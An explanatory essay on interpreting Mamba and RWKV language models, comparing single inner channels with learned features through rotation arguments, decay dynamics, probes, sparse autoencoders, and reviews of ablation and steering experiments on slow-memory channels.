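# Interpreting Mamba and RWKV: single channels versus learned features

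## What are channels and learned features in Mamba and RWKV?

Mamba and RWKV are two families of language model. Like other language models, they read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so their stored record of earlier tokens grows with the text. Mamba and RWKV instead keep a memory of fixed size, called the recurrent state, and update it at every token. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the first Mamba models in December 2023. RWKV, short for Receptance Weighted Key Value, is an open-source project led by Bo Peng, whose group described version 4 in May 2023 and version 7 in March 2025.

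A channel is a single entry in the long lists of numbers inside a model. Studying one channel at a time is the simplest way to investigate how the model arrives at its output. There is an unusual reason to try this in Mamba, because much of each layer processes every channel separately and keeps a small memory for each one. A learned feature is a pattern across many of these numbers, found by a training procedure.

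### One token through a Mamba layer

A Mamba model is a stack of identical layers along a residual stream, which is a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. In Mamba-130M, the smallest released model, this vector has 768 entries, its residual coordinates. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the vector, u, and processes it as Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, set out:

1. Two learned matrices project u up to two wider vectors, x and z. Gu and Dao widen by a factor of two, so in Mamba-130M each has 1,536 entries. Each entry of x is a channel.
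2. A short convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that same channel's last few values.
3. Each value then passes through the function SiLU(v) = v·σ(v), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Large positive values come out almost unchanged and large negative ones end up near zero.
4. In the recurrence, each channel updates its memory and reads out one number, y.
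5. The gate multiplies each channel's y by SiLU of the matching entry of z.
6. A last matrix projects the 1,536 products back down to 768 numbers, and the layer adds these to the residual stream.

In a Mamba block, the input and output projection matrices mix all the channels, while the convolution, recurrence and gate between them each act on one channel at a time.

The memory sits in the recurrence. Each channel has a handful of memory cells, its state modes (16 in the released Mamba models). For one channel and its mode n, the update at token t is

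hₙ(t) = exp(Δ(t)·Aₙ) · hₙ(t−1) + B̄ₙ(t) · x(t)

and the readout adds up the modes:

y(t) = Σₙ Cₙ(t) · hₙ(t) + D · x(t)

Aₙ is a negative number set during training, and the timestep Δ(t) is a positive number that the layer computes for each token. The factor exp(Δ(t)·Aₙ) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it is the fraction of the old content that the memory keeps. The second term of the update adds the token's input to the memory, scaled by B̄ₙ(t) = Bₙ(t)·(exp(Δ(t)·Aₙ) − 1)/Aₙ, which also depends on the timestep. C weights the modes at readout, and the learned number D lets some of the input bypass the memory.

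Gu and Dao prove that a simple case reduces to something familiar. With a single mode, A = −1 and B = 1, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input, and the old state's weight is e^(−Δ). Here are three tokens with invented inputs and timesteps, starting from an empty state:

| Token | Input x | Timestep Δ | Share kept, e^(−Δ) | Write, (1 − e^(−Δ))·x | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
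| 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −3 | 2.30 | 0.1 | −2.7 | −2.51 |

At token 2, the new state is 0.9·2 + 0.1 = 1.9. The small timestep at token 2 barely changes the memory, while the large one at token 3 nearly erases it. The final state is also the sum of the three writes, each shrunk by every later decay: 0.18 from the first, 0.01 from the second, and −2.7 from the third, which has not decayed. If C is 1 and D is 0, the channel outputs −2.51. A gate entry of z = 2 changes this output to −4.42, and z = 0 changes it to 0, but the state remains available to later tokens.

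The modes in a channel decay at different speeds. Gu and Dao start training with A at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so a timestep of 0.69 leaves half of the first mode, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third.

Mamba copies tokens much more accurately when Δ, B and C vary with the token. Gu and Dao tested this on a task in which the tokens to memorise sit at random distances from one another. The Mamba block got 99.8% right, compared with 56.4% for the same block with an older recurrence whose parameters don't depend on the input.

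Channels are only partly separate, though, because the layer computes Δ, B and C from the whole channel vector, and all channels use the same B and C. Each channel has its own timestep Δ, but the layer derives all the timesteps from a much shorter intermediate vector, so they cannot vary freely. Gu and Dao began with a single timestep for all channels, reasoning that if a token is irrelevant, every channel should ignore it. *MambaSL* (Jung and Kim, 2026), a paper on classifying time series, makes this coupling easy to see by writing out the channel index that most descriptions leave implicit. It also describes A as common to all channels, but Gu and Dao's algorithm gives each channel its own row of A. So each channel has its own memory and decay rates, but the other channels help determine what enters and leaves that memory.

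### What Mamba-2 changes

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, traded some of this independence for speed. Mamba-2 sorts its channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128, and every channel in a head has the same timestep and the same decay. The modes lose their separate speeds as well. In the notation of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, slightly adapted, one head follows

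H(t) = α(t) · H(t−1) + Δ(t) · B(t) x(t), with α(t) = exp(−Δ(t)·a)

where H is a table with one row per state mode and one column per channel, B(t) is a column of numbers, x(t) is a row, and α(t) and Δ(t) are single numbers. The tables are large. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, according to *GHOST* (2026), a paper on pruning, each layer has 64 heads of 64 channels with 128 modes per channel, or 524,288 numbers in all.

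In the original Mamba, one channel can keep its content at a token where a neighbouring channel discards all of its own. In Mamba-2, only separate heads can differ in this way. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of how Mamba models treat boundary tokens such as line breaks, raises the possibility that sharing a timestep within a head pushes that head to handle several classes of boundary.

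Mamba-2 makes two smaller changes that matter for experiments. It computes Δ, B and C directly from u, not from the channels. It also normalises the channels after the gate, so the size of one channel's output depends on the other channels in its normalisation group.

### RWKV, from a vector to a matrix

An RWKV layer has two blocks. The time-mixing block carries information between tokens, as attention does in a transformer. The channel-mixing block corresponds to a transformer's feed-forward network and has no memory beyond the previous token. Both begin with a token shift, which blends the current token's vector with the previous one's in learned proportions.

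Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, described version 4. Its time-mixing block turns the blended input into three vectors, the receptance r, the key k and the value v. Each channel then keeps two running sums:

a(t) = e^(−w) · a(t−1) + e^(k(t)) · v(t)

b(t) = e^(−w) · b(t−1) + e^(k(t))

The readout is roughly a divided by b, a weighted average of past values. Tokens with larger keys get more weight, and a token's weight is multiplied by e^(−w) for each step into the past. The exact formula also gives the current token a learned bonus. The block multiplies the average by its gate, σ(r), and an output matrix then mixes the channels before they reach the residual stream. Each channel has its own w, but w does not change with the text, and the key controls only how heavily a token counts, so version 4 has no real counterpart to Mamba's timestep.

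These vectors have the same width as the residual stream, but full matrices map between the two in both directions, so channel 5 of the time-mixing block does not correspond to residual coordinate 5.

The channel-mixing block projects its input to a wider hidden vector, squares the positive entries and sets the negative ones to zero. It then projects the result back to the original width and applies its own gate.

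In version 5, Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, replaced the two sums with a matrix for each head. The cell in row i and column j follows

S_ij(t) = w_i · S_ij(t−1) + k_i(t) · v_j(t)

Each column of the matrix follows Mamba's recurrence in different notation. The value v_j is the channel's input, the keys k_i correspond to B, and the receptance corresponds to C. A value coordinate is therefore the natural counterpart of a Mamba channel, and the entries in its column are its state modes. Version 6, from the same paper, lets the decays w_i change with the token.

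Version 7 departs further by adding a term to the state update that erases part of the content under a chosen key before the new value is written. Decay cannot target a single key in this way, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. The new term makes single cells harder to read, because the 64 cells of one channel's memory now exchange content at every token, although the memories of different channels remain separate. Version 7 also drops the gate from the channel-mixing block, which leaves an ordinary two-layer network.

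| Model | Memory of one channel | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Its state modes | Own timestep at each token, own learned rate for each mode |
| Mamba-2 | Its state modes | One value per head at each token |
| RWKV-4 | Two running sums | One learned value per channel, the same for every token |
| RWKV-5 | One column of its head's matrix | One learned value per cell, the same for every token and for all channels in the head |
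| RWKV-6 | One column of its head's matrix | As in RWKV-5, but varying with the token |
| RWKV-7 | 64 cells of its head's matrix | Varies with the token, and the cells also mix |

There is little interpretability research on RWKV, and it covers different versions of the architecture. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) used version 4 for one experiment and version 5 for another. A result about single channels in version 4 might well not hold in version 7.

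### Three meanings of "channel"

Papers on these models use the word "channel" for at least three different things. In the 2023 RWKV paper, channels are the coordinates of the model's main vector. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), which looks for channels that retain the beginning of a text, uses the word for the inner channels, each with its own set of modes. The pruning papers use it for state modes. *GHOST* calls them "state channels", and *PerfMamba* (2025) describes removing them as pruning at the "channel level". Chen and colleagues apply the word to entries of the recurrent state, and the "key channels" of RWKV-7 are also closer to modes than to channels in Mamba's sense. Gu and Dao use the symbol D inconsistently, for the number of channels in one part of their paper and for the width of the residual stream in another.

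In a layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, deleting one inner channel removes 128 memory cells. Deleting one state mode removes one cell from every channel in all the heads that share the same B and C, which can total 4,096 cells.

From here on, "channel" means an inner channel, which is an entry of x in Mamba or the matching coordinate of RWKV's time-mixing block. "Residual coordinate" means an entry of the residual stream, and "state mode" means a cell of a channel's memory.

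### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of a vector. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results (the dot product) measures how far the vector extends in that direction. A single channel is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Suppose a model has four coordinates and represents French text with the direction F = (½, ½, ½, ½) and computer code with G = (½, ½, −½, −½). French at strength 4 gives the vector (2, 2, 2, 2), and code at strength 4 gives (2, 2, −2, −2). A French comment inside a program gives their sum, (4, 4, 0, 0). The first coordinate is 2 for French alone and 2 for code alone, so it doesn't distinguish them. The third is 0 when both are present at equal strength, and also when neither is present. No coordinate has one meaning, but the dot products of the sum with F and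 G give the correct strengths, 4 and 4.

With only two features, we could still rotate the axes to give each feature its own coordinate. This is impossible in superposition, where a model represents more features than it has coordinates, so their directions have to overlap. Four coordinates allow at most four perpendicular directions. If a fifth feature, say legal language, uses (1, 0, 0, 0), then French at strength 4 produces a reading of 2 for legal language even if the text contains none. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at the same time.

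How does a researcher find directions? With labelled examples, one way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that computes d·x + b from a vector x and answers yes when the result is positive. Training picks the direction d and the offset b. Paulo and colleagues fitted seven types of linear probe to Mamba's residual stream. They also built steering vectors, for which they took the average activation over examples of a behaviour, subtracted the average over examples of its opposite, and added the difference back in while the model generated text. A good probe shows that the information is there to be read, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. (*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* uses "probe" for something else, a score that ranks units by how strongly they respond to a class of tokens.)

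A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. The encoder computes a strength for every entry,

f = ReLU(E·x + e)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions,

x̂ = W·f + c

and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength,

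‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The last term is the sparsity term, weighted by λ. Some versions drop it and keep only the k largest strengths. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each token, is a dictionary feature.

In the four-coordinate example, a dictionary that contains F can rebuild the French vector (2, 2, 2, 2) with one active entry of strength 4, at a penalty of 4λ. A dictionary made of the four single coordinates rebuilds it equally well but needs four entries of strength 2, at a penalty of 8λ. The penalty therefore pushes training toward F. The offset e helps with interference. An offset of −2 on the legal entry cancels the false reading from French text, but the entry then misses faint legal language.

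This objective doesn't measure what a direction means or how the model later uses it. People name a dictionary feature by reading the passages where it is strongest, and they have to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model relies on it.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a unit and measures how much worse the model performs, usually as the rise in prediction loss in nats. A rise of one nat means the right token became about 2.7 times less likely. To ablate a channel, the experimenter sets its value to zero or to its average. The choice matters because zeroing a channel whose value is always near 5, for example, can disrupt the rest of the model even when the channel carries no information.

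Ablating a direction of length 1 subtracts the part of the vector that points along it. The French comment has the vector (4, 4, 0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 4, 0, 0), which halves both the French and code signals. Removing F instead gives (2, 2, −2, −2), which leaves the code signal unchanged. If each coordinate had a single meaning, zeroing a coordinate would remove only that meaning, while ablating a mixed direction would affect several.

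In Mamba, the effect of silencing a channel also depends on where it is silenced. Silencing it after the gate removes only its contribution to the residual stream at that token. Silencing its input before the recurrence also changes Δ, B and C, and through them every other channel in the layer. Silencing the input is more local in Mamba-2, because Δ, B and C are computed from u.

Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used three runs. In the clean run the prompt is about Michael Jordan's sport, and the model answers basketball. In the corrupted run they replaced Jordan with Pelé, and the answer became soccer. The patched run repeats the Pelé prompt with one internal value copied from the clean run. Their indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that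 the copy restores:

(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". If that probability is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.5. Sen Sharma and colleagues also write of "ablating" a component when they paste in its value from the corrupted run, which is a patch and not a deletion. A patch before or inside the recurrence can also reach every later token, because the altered value enters the recurrent state.

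## Why might a single channel have a meaning of its own?

An experimenter who silences channel 7 assumes that it is a better unit to study than, say, the sum of channels 7 and 8. One way to test whether the model's design supports this assumption is to rotate the coordinates and see whether the model would then need a different kind of computation.

### The rotation test

Suppose a model multiplies a vector x by a matrix W. If we replace x with a rotated copy, xQ, and W with QᵀW, where Qᵀ undoes the rotation, the product is still xW, even though the vector's coordinates have changed. So if the model only reads and writes the vector through full matrices, its coordinates are arbitrary, and there is no architectural reason to expect coordinate 7 to mean anything. But if some step handles the coordinates one at a time, a rotated model would need a more complicated step to get the same result.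 The coordinates that keep the step simple are called a privileged basis.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ran this test on a transformer with 200 million parameters. They first removed a slight dependence on coordinates from its normalisation. Then they applied a random rotation, or its inverse, to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss barely changed from its initial value of about 3.02 nats.

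Training had nevertheless made the coordinates unequal. In a typical layer of the standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates reached extreme values. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when plain gradient descent replaces Adam. Training can therefore favour certain coordinates even when the rotation test shows that the architecture favours none.

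### What unequal decay does to a direction

Suppose two channels have one memory cell each, and at every token the first keeps 0.9 of its content and the second keeps 0.1. One token writes (1, 1) into the two cells, and no other token writes anything. Five tokens later, the first cell holds 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the second holds 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The write pointed midway between the two axes, but the remaining state points almost exactly along the first. If both channels had kept 0.9, the state would be (0.59, 0.59), which is shorter than the write but points in the same direction.

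Now describe the same memory by its rotated coordinates, s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The decay step becomes

s(t) = 0.5·s(t−1) + 0.4·d(t−1)

d(t) = 0.4·s(t−1) + 0.5·d(t−1)

Updating each coordinate now requires the value of the other. The 0.4 is half the difference between the two decays, so it would be zero if they were equal. In a diagonal recurrence, every cell decays separately. Apart from swapping or flipping axes, a rotation can mix only cells with equal decay if the recurrence is to stay diagonal. In Mamba the decays change with the text, so the mixed cells must have equal decays at every token.

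The rotated recurrence still gives the right answers, but the rotation destroys the separation between cells. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) proves that any fixed change of basis leaves the outputs unchanged if the writes and readouts change with it. If the basis could instead change with the text so far, any recurrence with invertible transitions could be rewritten without decay, but the writes and readouts might then depend on the whole preceding text.

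*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) derives the long-run behaviour of a pair of memory components that decay at different rates. The faster-decaying component shrinks relative to the slower one by a constant factor at each step, until the slower one dominates. In the example above, the ratio after five tokens is (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000.

### Which steps of a Mamba layer fix the axes?

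The residual stream passes through full matrices on its way into and out of each layer, so the architecture doesn't favour any particular coordinates for it. *LightMamba* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to help store Mamba-2's numbers in 4 bits. Such storage works badly when a few values are extreme, so the method rotates the activations to spread the extremes out. For the residual stream, it folds the rotations into the embedding table and the projection matrices, after separating out the normalisation's scaling factors.

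Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found a possible sign that Mamba's layers share a common basis in the residual stream. On a task about who receives a gift, they removed about half the layers of a 370-million-parameter model with little loss of accuracy. They point out that this result also fits a model that uses several spaces at different depths.

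Inside the layer the situation changes, because the steps between the two projections act on each channel separately:

- **Convolution.** Each channel has its own filter. If one channel's filter copies the current token and another's copies the previous token, a mixture of the two combines values from different times, and no single filter can reproduce it.
- **SiLU.** Channel values of 2 and −2 become 1.76 and −0.24. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply SiLU and rotate back, we get 1.89 and −1.89 instead.
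- **Timestep.** In the original Mamba each channel has its own Δ, so two channels can decay differently even if they have learned the same rates.
- **Gate.** It multiplies each channel by a different number at each token. A rotation passes through only if the gate values of the mixed channels are equal.

Even changing the scale of one channel is difficult. Methods for compressing transformers often multiply a channel by a constant and cancel the constant in a neighbouring matrix. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *MambaQuant* that SiLU and the recurrence interfere with this in Mamba. They had to modify SiLU itself to accommodate the constant.

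Mamba's channels share B and C, which is why *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) calls them only "nominally independent". The layer computes B and C with full matrices, which can absorb a rotation of their input, so sharing them neither favours the channel axes nor removes the preference for those axes that the other steps create.

### How the answer changes between versions

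In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one decay. Wei and colleagues conclude that its recurrence cannot be rotated, because multiplying element by element does not commute with a rotation. That is true of a list of different decays, and so of rotations that mix heads. Within one head the decay is a single number α, and for any rotation R of the head's channels

(αH + Bx)R = α(HR) + B(xR)

where H is the head's memory table. The recurrence has the same form before and after. So within a Mamba-2 head, the argument for single channels rests entirely on the convolution and SiLU before the recurrence and the gate after it.

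A channel's output can be written as a weighted sum of its own past inputs, with one weight for each earlier token. These weights resemble an attention pattern, so *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) treats each channel of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a large model of the original Mamba type, as the analogue of an attention head. Each layer has 4,096 channels, and the study samples 200 per layer. In Mamba-2, by contrast, the channels of one head have identical weights because they share their decay, B and C.

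The case for single channels is strongest in RWKV-4. Each channel has its own decay, key, running sums and gate. Two channels with equal decay still can't be mixed, because they give different weights to the same token.

RWKV-5 differs because the decay rates in its matrix memory belong to the key coordinates. All the value coordinates, the counterparts of Mamba's channels, decay at the same rate under a given key. Rotating them therefore preserves the form of the recurrence, and the rotation can be absorbed into the matrix that produces the values. The key coordinates decay at unequal rates, which fixes their axes. The recurrence therefore separates the state modes but allows channels to be mixed within a head, so the case for interpreting single channels depends mostly on the output gate.

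RWKV-7 also mixes the key coordinates, because it erases content along a key direction that changes with the token. Suppose a two-cell memory holds (1, 0), one token erases everything along (1, 0), and another erases everything along (1, 1). Ignoring decay, applying the tokens in that order leaves (0, 0). In the opposite order, the first erasure leaves (½, −½) and the second leaves (0, −½). Diagonal steps give the same result in any order, so no fixed basis can make both of these erasures diagonal. Rochau proves that a basis making every transition diagonal exists exactly when the transitions all commute and each can be made diagonal on its own. Mamba and Mamba-2 meet this condition, and RWKV-7 in general doesn't.

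Within a head, RWKV-7's recurrence still favours no particular axes for the values. However, every layer after the first blends each value coordinate with the same coordinate from the first layer (Peng et al.). Because the model computes a separate proportion for each coordinate, this blending does favour the value axes.

Residual stream coordinates also have a special status in RWKV that they lack in Mamba, because RWKV's token shift uses a separate learned proportion for each coordinate before any matrix has mixed them.

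| Version | Channels in the recurrence | State modes in the recurrence | Other steps that fix the channel axes | Residual coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Fixed by separate timesteps and decay rates | Fixed by separate decay rates | Convolution, SiLU, gate | Free |
| Mamba-2 | Free within a head | Free within a head | Convolution, SiLU, gate | Free |
| RWKV-4 | Fixed by separate decays and keys | No separate modes | Gate | Fixed by token shift |
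| RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 | Free within a head | Fixed by separate decays | Gate | Fixed by token shift |
| RWKV-7 | Free within a head | Mixed at every token | Blend with first-layer values, gate | Fixed by token shift |

"Free" means that a rotation leaves the form of the computation unchanged. The RWKV rows follow from the published equations, whereas Wei and colleagues rotated the residual stream of trained Mamba-2 models. As Liang and Song describe, Mamba-3, the 2026 successor, rotates pairs of state modes as they decay. Its smallest separate piece of memory is therefore a pair.

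### A privileged basis is not one meaning per channel

The model handles channels separately, which is a reason to look at single channels, but this doesn't mean that each channel stands for one thing. That depends on what the model learned to represent in each channel during training.

Suppose a model has to track whether it is inside a quotation and whether it is inside a list. It writes (1, 1) for the quotation and (1, −1) for the list. If the two channels keep 0.9 and 0.1 of their values per token, then five tokens later both writes have become 0.59 in the first channel and nearly zero in the second, which makes them hard to distinguish. Unequal decay therefore makes the model less likely to spread a lasting feature over fast and slow channels. But if both channels keep 0.9, the two writes stay distinct, and each channel responds to both quotations and lists. With more slow channels,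 superposition is also possible.

Feed-forward neurons in transformers also have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. But researchers still find many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

There is some direct evidence of shared use in Mamba. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* measured how strongly each channel's timestep responds to four classes of token: the start of the text, line breaks, punctuation and whitespace. The share of channels that responded clearly to exactly two classes ranged from 13.8% in the smallest original Mamba model to 29.6% in the largest. This evidence against single meanings is limited, because a channel that responds to both line breaks and the start of a text might represent one thing, such as "a new passage begins here". The measurements also cover only the timestep, and a channel's content could be more or less specific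 than its timestep response.

Some channels also hold their content much longer than others, and some produce extreme activations, but neither fact shows how many things a channel represents.

### What each view predicts

If channels are the units of meaning, ablating a few well-chosen ones should remove one ability and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly intact. If features are spread over many channels, ablating one channel should slightly damage many unrelated abilities, and ablating a learned direction should be more selective. Finding that some channels matter more than others doesn't distinguish these views, because a channel that carries many features would also matter more. A better control is to rotate a group of channels at random and ablate the same number of rotated coordinates. If ablating the original channels is no more selective, there is no reason to treat them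 as units of meaning. In Mamba-2 the experimenter also has to choose between ablating channels and heads, and probe-guided ablations give clearer results for channels in the original Mamba than for heads in Mamba-2.

If single channels have meanings of their own, a probe that uses only the best channel, or a handful, should read a property almost as well as a probe that uses the whole vector. Otherwise, the gap should be large, and accuracy should rise gradually as the probe gets more channels. Comparing the small probe with the full one is more informative than checking whether the full probe spreads its weights, because several channels may carry copies of the same information.

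A sparse autoencoder can also test whether single channels have meanings. Its training objective doesn't favor the channel axes, because rotating the activations leaves the squared error unchanged and the sparsity penalty applies to the strengths of the dictionary features. If most of these features still had one large weight and hundreds of tiny ones, that would be good evidence that single channels have meanings. If meaning is instead distributed, the weights should be spread over many channels, and there should be more useful features than channels. This test requires training the autoencoder on the activations of the channels themselves. An autoencoder trained on Mamba's residual stream can find useful features, but it can't show whether the channels have meanings.

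In the original Mamba, channels decay at different rates. If content is stored along a direction that spans fast and slow channels, that direction turns as the content ages, so the initial direction should describe recent content in the recurrent state better than old content. Within a Mamba-2 head, channels decay at the same rate, so the initial direction should still describe old content, only with a weaker signal.

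## What happens when chosen channels are silenced or amplified?

A channel that forgets slowly can still hold information from the start of a text when the model reaches the end. If the model uses that information, damaging its slow channels should hurt recall of early material more than damaging other channels. Muhammad Cendekia Airlangga and colleagues tested this in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*.

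### Recalling the first item in a list

They gave the model a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and then repeated the opening of one of them, "Mike likes". The model was correct if its top prediction was the right name, here Sara. Each list had between 8 and 128 statements, no name appeared in more than one statement, and every word was a single token. They averaged accuracy over 50 lists for each position in the list. Most of the experiments used Falcon-Mamba-7B, and they repeated the main ones on the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba.

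Recall was best near the beginning and end of the list and worst in the middle. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call the two advantages primacy and recency. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues found that the balance between the two differed from model to model across four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models.

Recency is easy to explain in Mamba, because recent tokens have gone through fewer steps of decay. Primacy is harder, since the first item has gone through the most. Airlangga and colleagues suspected that a few channels hardly decay at all. To find them, they multiplied together each mode's decay factors, from the second token to the last one before the query:

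Mₙ = exp(Δ(2)·Aₙ) · exp(Δ(3)·Aₙ) · … · exp(Δ(T)·Aₙ)

This memory coefficient is the fraction of the first token's write that remains in mode n at the end of the list. A channel counts as long-term memory if more than 70% of its modes have a coefficient of at least 0.7, which means at least 12 modes for a channel with 16.

Suppose a mode keeps 0.99 of its content at every token. It has 0.90 of the original write left after 10 tokens, 0.70 after about 35, and 0.37 after 100. If each statement is three words and a full stop, a list of eight statements has 32 tokens. The mode decays 31 times over that list, ends with 0.73 and passes. On a list of 16 statements it ends with 0.53 and fails. So a channel that behaves the same way throughout can qualify on a short list and not on a long one.

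The rule about modes also makes the test stricter than the 0.7 figure suggests. If a channel's decay rates had stayed at Gu and Dao's starting values, its twelfth mode would decay twelve times as fast as its first. The first would then have to keep 0.97 of its content over the whole list for the twelfth to keep 0.7.

In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the channels that pass the cut-off cluster in a few layers, with unusually many in layer 17. Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most of these channels and set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first item dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of randomly selected channels. The drop, which they plot but don't quantify, also appeared on lists of 16 and 32 statements, and stricter or looser cut-offs gave similar results.

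In the smaller Mamba, the largest drop came from a broader intervention, with cut-offs of 0.5 instead of 0.7, again in three layers. The effect was weaker on lists of 32. Airlangga and colleagues suggest that a smaller model spreads its long-term memory over more layers, and that its recall of the first item of a long list is already poor. Both are plausible. But the researchers chose the cut-offs of 0.5 because those produced the biggest drop, so the result for this model probably overstates the effect that a rule fixed in advance would produce.

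### Does slow decay make a channel a memory for something?

The experiment gives causal evidence that Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the recurrent state of these channels to recall the first item, and that the rest of the model can't fully make up for the loss. A decay score alone couldn't show this. I would be more careful about claiming that the channels are specialised, because much of the pattern follows from how the intervention works.

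Setting a decay factor to zero at one token deletes whatever the channel held before that token, but the token's own write still goes through. This roughly amounts to wiping the channels partway through the first statement, although Airlangga and colleagues describe it as blocking early information from entering them. Writes from later statements are unaffected, so the intervention almost guarantees that recent items survive. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that the slow channels serve only early memory.

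The random control has a related weakness, because most randomly selected channels decay quickly and would have lost the first statement anyway. Wiping them early therefore removes little that the model could have used later. A stricter test would compare some slow channels with other slow channels that have the same memory coefficients.

The coefficient also measures only how well a channel keeps its content, and a channel may have very little to keep. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a paper on retrieval failures in Mamba, describes a trade-off in which a small timestep preserves the old state but discounts the new input. For example, two channels might each receive an input of 4 at the first token and then keep 0.99 of their state at each of the next 31 tokens. One has a timestep of 0.69 at the first token and stores 2, while the other has a timestep of 0.01 and stores 0.04. At the end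 they hold 1.46 and 0.03. Both have a coefficient of 0.73, because the product starts at the second token.

Which channels pass may also depend on the text. Airlangga and colleagues drew up their list of channels by running the model once on a single input. In a separate experiment, they fed the model 64-token sequences in which one token recurred at regular intervals. When the token recurred more often, the average timestep was smaller and decay was therefore slower. So a channel could pass on repetitive text but fail on varied prose.

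These results don't show what a slow channel represents. After "Mike likes Sara", it might hold the name Sara, the link between Mike and Sara, or only a sign that the list began here. Wiping the channel could damage recall in all three cases. Activation patching could separate them by copying in the slow channels from a run in which Mike likes Todd and checking whether the answer changes to Todd. Repeating the patch with random mixtures of the same slow channels would test whether the individual channels matter or only the space they span.

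*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) found that Mamba lost significantly more information about numbers and variables, names of organisations, and dialects other than Standard American English. Mamba also tended to forget tokens that were rare in its training data. These results describe Mamba's memory as a whole, so they don't show which channels hold which kinds of content.

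### Helping slow channels instead of wiping them

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, arrived at a similar division of channels while working on Mamba's poor performance on texts much longer than those it trained on. They call a channel "global" if its cumulative decay over a text of training length, averaged over its modes, stays above a threshold, and "local" otherwise. In Mamba-130M, which was trained on 2,000 tokens at a time, some of the channels they plotted drew on almost the whole text and others only on a short stretch.

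The global channels fail on longer texts because decay compounds. A channel that keeps half its content over 2,000 tokens keeps only 0.4% over 16,000 at the same rate. Ye and colleagues therefore made the global channels skip tokens with small timesteps. At a skipped token, the global channels neither decay nor write, while the local channels update as usual. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on LongBench-E, a set of tasks on long documents, to as much as 4.8 times that of the unmodified models.

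This result complements the wiping experiment because here an intervention on slow channels improves performance, and accidental improvement is less likely than accidental damage. It supports the view that slow channels limit what Mamba can use from a long text. The finding still concerns the length of time that channels retain information.

The same score would select different units in other architectures. In Mamba-2 it can rank heads but not the channels within a head, because those channels share a decay, as Liang and Song describe. In RWKV-4 a researcher could read each channel's retention directly from the weights. In RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 the score would select state modes. Airlangga and colleagues did not test any RWKV models, and whether slow channels support primacy in them is an open question.

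### "Activation subspaces" that are single coordinates

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations in one layer of Mamba-130M by a constant. They reported better performance on a range of benchmarks without retraining the model.

They call the selected units "activation subspaces", a term that normally suggests combinations of many coordinates. To compute them, they give each token t an importance weight w(t) between 0 and 1, derived from an attention-like reading of the recurrence, and add up the layer's activation vectors:

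s = Σₜ w(t) · h(t)

The weights combine values across tokens but not across coordinates, so entry 5 of s comes only from entry 5 of the activations. The appendix identifies each "subspace" by a single index between 0 and 767, so each is one coordinate of a vector as wide as the residual stream, not one of the 1,536 channels on which the recurrence acts in each layer of Mamba-130M.

Mamba's architecture doesn't single out coordinates of this kind, so the case for single channels doesn't depend on the experiment's outcome.

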